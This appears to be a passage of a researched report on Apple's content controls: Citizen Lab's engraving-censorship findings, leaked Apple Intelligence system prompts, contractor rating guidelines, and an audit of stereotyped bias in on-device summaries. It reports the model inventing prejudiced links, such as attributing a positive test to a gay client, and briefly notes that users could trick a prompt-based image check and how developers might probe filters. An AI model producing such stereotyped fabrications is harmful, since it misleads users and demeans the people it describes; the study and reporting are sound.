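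Apple applied 1,045 of the rules in mainland China, and 458 of those were political. It refused the Chinese words for "politics" and "human rights", and the names of dissidents and news organizations such as Voice of America. It also applied 174 of the political rules in Hong Kong, including one against "freedom of the press", and 29 in Taiwan, where Citizen Lab knew of no law that could require them. The researchers found no political rules in the other three regions, though they had tested far fewer English words than Chinese ones.

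The study also explains some of Apple's uneven treatment of slurs. Apple seems to have built its lists for Western languages in blocks and combined them by region. Canada got the American, British and French blocks, while the United States got only the American one. "Nazi" was in the French block, so Canada was the only one of the six regions where Apple refused to engrave it. An anti-Asian slur was in the British block but not the American one, so customers in the United States could have it engraved. Nobody outside Apple knows why the American block left out both words.

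### Where the engraving lists came from

Apple appears to have copied much of its Chinese list from other companies. Citizen Lab found long runs of consecutive entries in older lists that Apple also blocked, and compared the odds of this happening by chance to rolling fifty sixes in a row. That comparison overstates the evidence, because censorship lists group similar terms together, and a company that blocks one term is likely to block its neighbours. The individual entries are more convincing. Apple refused to engrave the address of a fan forum that had closed in 2005, and insults aimed at the staff who run online games. These entries make sense in a game company's chat filter, where the researchers found them, but not in a filter for iPad engravings.

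Apple then seems to have made the Hong Kong and Taiwan lists by deleting entries from the mainland one. Every Chinese rule in Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one in Hong Kong also applied on the mainland. Some of the Hong Kong and Taiwan rules contained simplified characters that Apple did not let customers there engrave, so those rules must have been left over from the mainland list. The American terms in the Danish mail-reply list of 2025 look like a milder case of Apple reusing one region's list in another.

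Apple's chief privacy officer, Horvath (2021), answered Citizen Lab's questions the day before the study came out. Horvath wrote that Apple had no single global list, that its teams weighed local laws and cultural sensitivities, and that "no third parties or government agencies" had taken part. The process relied largely on manual curation, which sometimes led to mistaken refusals. Strictly read, the denial of third-party involvement could be true even if Apple's staff had copied published lists, since Horvath also said they drew on a range of sources. Such copying would be much harder to reconcile with a careful review of each entry.

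Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) reports that when the researchers repeated their tests in February 2022, Apple had since dropped 31 rules in Taiwan, nearly all of them political, but had kept its political rules in Hong Kong. The researchers wrote to Apple to ask why and had received no answer when they published eleven days later.

For the second round, Citizen Lab also used word lists from a profanity filter that Apple had included in iOS 14.8 for Siri's captions. The filter, which was off by default, had a separate list for each language and paired every word with a version partly or wholly replaced by asterisks. Citizen Lab extracted the lists from the software and read them in full, much as BlueFalconHD later did with the override files. The Siri lists contained no Chinese political terms, which suggests that Apple decided separately to put such terms in the engraving filter.

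Testing the Siri words on the engraving service also revealed, in every region, rules that the first study's half-million entries had missed. Outsiders can only sample the engraving list because it stays on Apple's servers.

### The system prompts in a macOS beta

Apple released the first beta of macOS 15.1 on July 29, 2024. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, credits the Reddit user devanxd2000 with finding the system prompts in one of the beta's folders. They were plain text, so anyone who had installed the beta could read them.

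There is good reason to think the prompts were genuine. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reports that the site obtained some of Apple's summary prompts from people familiar with the project before Apple announced its AI features. The same prompts then appeared in the beta.

Much of the text in the prompts concerns length and format. Apple told the model to summarize messages in no more than ten words and to suggest answers of about two words to questions in an email. A few prompts also limit content, and these limits differ between features. For Memories, which makes video stories from a user's photos, Apple ruled out anything religious, political, violent or sexual, and anything "negative, sad or provocative". A story about a funeral or a church wedding would seem to break these rules.

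The prompt for sorting image requests into safe and unsafe is narrower. Besides the categories already mentioned, its list includes drugs, harassment, hate and violence, but not politics, religion or sadness. Apple evidently wanted Memories to have a cheerful tone, but for pictures it only wanted to keep out serious harm. The prompt doesn't define its categories, so what counts as "hate" or "toxic" depends on what the model learned in training.

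The Memories prompt also includes instructions to write a subtitle that is a "safer version of the title" and a generic caption for each chapter, according to the text MacRumors published. Apple probably wanted something harmless to show if a later check rejected the first choice. If so, a user might never notice that a filter had rejected the original text.

Several people doubted that the prompts would work. Willison expected users to trick the image check easily, since it relies on a model reading text that the user controls. Commentators quoted in a German news report, heise online's *AI*, similarly argued that having ordinary software check the format of the model's answer and try again is safer than relying on the model to follow instructions. A blocklist has the same advantage over a prompt, because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

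None of this coverage includes a reply from Apple. The company still uses prompts to steer its models' behavior. In June 2026 Max Weinbach, who was testing the new Siri, reported an opening instruction that Siri has no emotions, body, gender or nationality. Saleem, in *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It’s A Software*, takes this as an attempt to avoid controversies over bias.

### Guidelines for the people who rate Apple's AI

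Apple also hires contractors to judge its models' answers, and in September 2025 Politico reported on the guidelines these raters follow, having seen two versions. Raters used the first in 2024 and early 2025, and Apple issued the second in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. About 200 people do the work in Barcelona for Transperfect, a translation and data company, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. The guidelines were leaked internal documents that Apple had never shipped to customers.

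MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) reports that an older version of Apple's rules called intolerance harmful and linked it to "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality", and that Apple removed this passage in March, along with a mention of systemic racism. Apple still described discrimination as harmful, but it now listed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs as a controversial topic.

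In the March version, Apple also added DEI policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to its list of sensitive subjects, which already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. References to Trump rose from 3 to 11. Both versions include a test question asking why Trump supporters are "so radical". Apple originally told raters that this might be discrimination based on political affiliation. In March, it told them to look closely at the word "radical", which could seem inflammatory and stereotype a whole group.

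iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* reports that Apple and its executives also became a sensitive subject, and that raters had to watch for remarks about Tim Cook and even Steve Jobs. This is more direct evidence of Apple guarding its image than anything Tildes readers found in the override files.

Subjects labelled sensitive are still allowed, however. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* explains that raters should pay close attention to them and expect more context and evidence in the answer. The article describes the March changes as routine updates and notes that the 125-page document, as Politico described it, contains no order to favour Trump. According to 9to5Mac, Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave toward Trump.

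Apple told Politico that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses to test its models. It did not deny the specific changes. Transperfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also rejected the claims and said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year with no change of policy.

These denials are consistent with most of what Politico described, because a company can reword its guidelines heavily and still say that its policy is the same. Political caution is a plausible reason for removing "systemic racism" and marking DEI as controversial so soon after the change of government. It explains the additions of Kashmir and Crimea less well, since any company selling phones worldwide might want to handle those topics carefully. With more than 70 updates in a year, comparing two versions can't show who asked for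 a given change or why.

### Bias in summaries

The nonprofit AI Forensics instead tested what the on-device model writes. Its researchers built an app on the Foundation Models framework and had the model summarize more than 10,000 texts. They published the results in *On-Device Foundational Biases* in February 2026.

For the test on ethnicity they wrote 200 fictitious news stories and made four versions of each, changing only whether the main character was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The model summarized every version ten times, which gave 8,000 summaries. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports how often the summaries kept the person's ethnicity:

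| Main character | Summaries that mention ethnicity |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

The model omitted people's ethnicity from summaries much more often when they were White. Omitting it is often right, because a summary has to leave things out, but doing so unevenly is a problem.

For the test on gender, the researchers wrote more than 70,000 short scenarios about two people in different jobs, with a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. The model instead assigned the pronoun to one person 77% of the time, and 67% of those assignments followed a stereotype, such as matching "she" to a nurse or "he" to a surgeon. Together, these figures mean that about half of all the scenarios ended in a stereotyped guess.

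Another 900 scenarios covered traits such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In 15% of them, the model stated a connection that was not in the text, and 72% of these invented connections matched a common prejudice. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and included a positive test result for one of the two without identifying which. The model's summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

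Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third the size of Apple's model, invented connections in 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of those connections were stereotyped. Across 900 scenarios, that comes to roughly 32 stereotyped connections, compared with about 97 for Apple's model. Apple therefore can't blame the problem on needing a model small enough to fit on a phone.

The scenarios were artificial, as AI Forensics acknowledges. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* describes the deliberately ambiguous pronouns as the study's biggest flaw, because real messages may seldom contain them. That is a fair objection to using the 77% as an estimate of everyday errors, but it doesn't affect the ethnicity test, which had no ambiguity. The findings are also limited more generally because the researchers accessed the model through the framework. Apple's own notification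 summaries use an adapter trained for that job, so they could perform better or worse.

Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a response from Apple. When the BBC complained in December 2024 about false summaries of its news, Apple switched off summaries for news apps, but not for personal messages, while it worked on a fix.

No blocklist could have caught these errors. "Gay client tests positive" contains no slur, and every word in it could appear in an accurate summary of another message. A rule against "gay" would block those accurate summaries too, and it would not stop the model from linking the Syrian student to terrorism. To find the mistake, a filter would have to compare the summary with the original text. Even that would miss the bias in the ethnicity test, where each summary may be accurate and the bias shows only across thousands of them.

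### How the kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | What outsiders could see | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Engraving tests, 2021 and 2022 | Rules in force when the researchers tested them | Rules that no test word set off |
| System prompts, 2024 | Instructions to the model in a test version | Whether the model obeyed them |
| Override files, June 2025 | The exact text of the filter rules | Which rules were in use, and how often they matched |
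| Rating guidelines, September 2025 | What Apple asked raters to look for | How their ratings changed the model |
| Summary audit, 2026 | What the model wrote about chosen texts | Why it did so, and how often it happens in real messages |

Citizen Lab knew that every rule it found in the engraving study was working, but it could not know how many it had missed. The override files contain the complete text of each list, though they don't prove that Apple was applying it.

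An app developer whose request fails could shorten it a little at a time, as Citizen Lab did with engravings, and look up what remains in the published lists. If a blocklist is responsible, the request should keep failing as long as it contains the listed term, whatever the surrounding words. A guardrail model's result would be more likely to change with the context. This method would work only if the request, not the model's answer, had triggered the check.
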